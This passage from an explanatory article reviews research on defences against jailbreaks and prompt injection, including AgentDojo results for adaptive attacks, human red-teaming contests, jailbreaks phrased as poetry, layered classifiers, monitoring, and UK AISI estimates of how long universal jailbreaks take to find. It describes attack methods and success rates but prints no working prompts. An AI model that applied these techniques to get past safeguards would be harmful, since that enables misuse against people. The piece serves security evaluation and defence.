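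The other ten defences target prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested most of them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, using 80 attack scenarios. The table shows their results averaged over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, and MetaSecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained further to resist injections. The static attack is a fixed template supplied with AgentDojo, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

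| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 93% | 69% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 14% | 86% | 65% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 13% | 91% | 70% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 13% | 90% | 36% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifier | 16% | 91% | 69% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 16% | 78% | 57% |
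| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 61% | 40% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 6% | 85% | 60% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a static test overstating a defence's protection. It stopped nearly every static attack, but the adaptive search succeeded 61% of the time. The rate was 93% for undefended models, so PIGuard did provide some protection. However, it also prevented the agents from completing many of their ordinary tasks.

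The static test can mislead even without a defence. GPT-5 Mini on its own resisted the fixed template every time, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Mia and colleagues argue that testers should judge a defence by what it adds to the model's own resistance. By that measure, Prompt Guard 2 added almost nothing here, because it lowered the search's average success rate by only two percentage points.

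Prompt Guard 2 is the successor to the classifier that stopped every LAA prompt in *JailbreakRadar*, and the search received its verdict and confidence score as feedback. This is close to the experiment that Chu and colleagues did not run. However, Prompt Guard 2 missed most of the static attacks too, so the result doesn't show a strong filter failing once the attacker adapts. The experiment also concerns injections, and the search could write new text instead of reworking a known jailbreak. These studies don't test whether GPTFuzz or AutoDAN could get past a classifier that recognises their seeds.

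Some headline contrasts in the paper by Nasr and colleagues are larger than those in its detailed results. They write that static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their own search exceeded 95% against both. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resists injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static rate was 28%. The 95% figure leaves out GPT-5 Mini, on which the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

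On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to first succeed without a defence and 21 with Prompt Guard 2. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search had not succeeded after 800 queries. Knowing how the defence worked raised the search's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because an injection was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results therefore don't show that every defence against injection fails, but the systems they left out suit only a limited range of tasks. It's hard to see how planning first could stop a jailbreak, where the attacker is the person giving the instructions.

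### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could see the agent's responses, but nobody told them that a defence might be present. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The researchers report that participants beat every challenge.

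In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario independently, while the search had a single run and its results varied a lot between runs.

The gap between individuals and the search is smaller. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The results therefore support the claim that a large group of motivated people will get past the defences, but not that a typical person is better at it than a program.

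The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of how well a defence worked in the contest. On five of the six models tested with Prompt Guard 2, that share was higher with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with the defence and 9.3% without. Prompt Guard 2 is unlikely to have made the attacks easier. The contest rewarded short prompts, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, which could have raised the rate on some challenges more than others.

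### Human attackers over several turns

An older study had already found a large gap between human and automated jailbreak attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do) to test four defences applied to Llama 3 8B, using 240 *HarmBench* requests. All four defences changed the model through training. The study tested no prompt classifiers or perplexity filters, so its results don't show whether a filter would have stopped these attackers.

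Up to three people attempted each request, working independently for at most 30 minutes each. They could hold a conversation with the model, whereas the automated attacks sent one prompt. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and the seeded AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, on the three defences whose models were public. They counted a request as an automated success if any of the six attacks worked, but the human red-teamers' success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher, depending on the defence. The fourth defence, Cygnet, was available only through its developer's interface. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests.

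The ranking of the defences also changed. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often than RR.

This experiment can't separate the effect of human-written attacks from the effect of multiple turns. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, so a person limited to one message might have done much worse. The red-teamers could also adjust how randomly the model chose its words, while the automated attacks ran with their default settings. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two rates.

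A successful attack took the red-teamers only 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. But if three people each spend up to half an hour on each of 240 requests, testing one defence could take up to 360 hours of work, which helps to explain why researchers so often use automated attacks instead.

Li and colleagues also tested whether human red-teamers could recover biological knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. The red-teamers succeeded on about 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined. Their success rate was lower than on any of the *HarmBench* tests, which may have been because they had no technical training in biosecurity and couldn't judge whether the model's answers were right.

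Later results suggest that the gap between human and automated attacks has narrowed, so the weak automated attacks of 2024 are poor evidence of what programs can do now. In 2025, the reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work across a range of harmful requests.

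### New prompts and a new form

A "hand-written" attack can come from a fixed, published prompt or from a person who writes a new prompt after each failure. A filter can learn to block a published prompt such as AIM every time because the text never changes, but it has no fixed wording to learn when a person keeps writing new prompts. In *JailbreakRadar*, the hand-written prompts were among the easiest attacks to block, while the people in the two studies above were among the hardest attackers to stop. These results are compatible because Chu and colleagues tested old prompts, while the other two teams tested people who could write new ones.

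Poetry is a recent example of a human-devised form that safety training had apparently not prepared models for. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) presented harmful requests as verse to 25 commercial and open models. Poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% on some providers' models. By May 2026, the researchers had tricked 31 systems this way, according to The Indian Express.

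The team also had a language model turn ordinary harmful requests into poems. These succeeded about 43% of the time, well above the rate for the same kind of request in prose. Once someone has devised a form that works, a program can apparently produce many examples of it, even if they are less effective. The 19-point gap may not be entirely due to better writing, because the two sets may also have contained different requests.

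The result looks like a case of mismatched generalisation. The Indian Express quotes Bisconti as saying that poetry is one of many styles that can get past the safeguards. If so, training a model to handle harmful poems would fix one weakness and leave others. A classifier trained to react to verse would also raise false alarms, since many people ask chatbots for poems, whereas very few have a harmless reason to send a copy of AIM.

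The main finding is about whether the models answer or refuse. It doesn't establish how well the poems would get past a separate filter, especially one that also checks the model's answer.

### Layers, monitoring and account bans

Developers don't claim that any single safeguard is unbreakable. The Indian Express quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Companies also monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour and ban users who break the rules.

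The benefit of layering filters depends on whether the same prompt can pass all of them. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that both filters miss, so the combined miss rate can be much higher than 1%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

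Monitoring can make each failed attempt risky for the attacker. If each attempt carried a hypothetical 5% chance of losing the account, an attacker would have a 34% chance of completing 21 attempts and a 0.6% chance of completing 100. The search needed a median of 21 attempts against Prompt Guard 2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker may be able to open new accounts, but the tests by Nasr and colleagues included no penalty for failed attempts, so they probably understate the difficulty of attacking a closely monitored service. The search also received the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service needn't reveal.

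In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker who triggers several warnings while looking for a jailbreak may therefore face a stricter model for the rest of the search.

Bans and monitoring also have limits. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's monitoring detected a Chinese state-sponsored group only after it had started using Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 companies and government agencies. AI companies have to watch an enormous volume of activity and are reluctant to ban legitimate customers. The security firm LayerX reported a way past Claude's safeguards that was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped attackers, but it could also have prevented companies from testing their own networks.

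Filtering an agent's final answer can also come too late. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory or use of tools could be unsafe even when a defence had made its final response safe. The attack success rate measured on final answers may therefore be low even when harm occurred earlier in the task.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to defend against universal jailbreaks. They are filters trained from written rules about what content to allow and block. People spent thousands of hours attacking the system, according to the subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). This is a much more demanding test than replaying old jailbreaks, because the attackers could react to each failure.

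The grading was also more demanding than in most of the studies discussed so far. A language model used a rubric for each question to check whether the answer covered a set number of the listed topics, had technical depth and gave concrete steps. Incomplete answers could count if they made significant progress. In *JailbreakRadar*, general advice could be enough, so the two studies' success rates can't be compared directly.

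The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026. It describes work on probes, which detect signs of harm in a model's internal activity, and on two-stage classifiers, which can reserve the check that needs more compute for suspicious cases. Red-teamers attacked the system with support from HackerOne, a company that organises security testing. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested various versions. Outside testing matters because a developer's own team may share the assumptions behind the defence.

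### How long universal jailbreaks take to find

UK AISI measures the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is often more informative than a success rate when every system eventually fails. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably obtained forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

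In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in a leading system. Breaking another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. This roughly 40-fold increase suggests that defenders can gain a lot just by blocking publicly known attacks. Two systems can't establish a general trend, though, and AISI found that some other recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks.

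Protection also varied by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests one reason for such differences is that developers can block a subject with few harmless uses more aggressively without inconveniencing many people. Some filters also cover only particular subjects. A company can therefore claim strong safeguards against biological misuse while the same model remains easy to jailbreak for something else.

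More capable models do not seem to be much more resistant to attack. AISI used results from a public contest to compare models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes improvements in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

An attacker who spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak can reuse it to get more harmful answers until the developer notices. How quickly the developer fixes it therefore matters as much as how hard it was to find. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again. OpenAI says this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product fixes and others to enforcement of its usage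 policies.

In 2026, experts at UK AISI still took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards before the update. It also can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, because it concerns cyber misuse.

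According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI reports a more encouraging result for the released model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

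The two accounts of GPT-5.6 may both be right. AISI's experts attacked pre-release versions, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they reported. FAR.AI's result also depends on the attacks its testers tried, and they may have missed a cheaper jailbreak. Still, both accounts are better evidence than a social media post announcing a universal jailbreak, because such posts usually leave out how many requests were tested and whether anyone checked the answers.

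None of these obstacles apply when the attacker can download the model. Anyone running an open model can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and its developer can't repair copies that people already have. AISI still sees value in protecting the most capable and widely used systems, because this can delay when a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain and give others time to prepare.

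OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests as well as internal and external attempts to break it. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from past testing no longer work. These static checks can show whether an old weakness has returned, but only the attempts by people or programs that could adapt to Astra's defences can indicate how it would handle a new attack.
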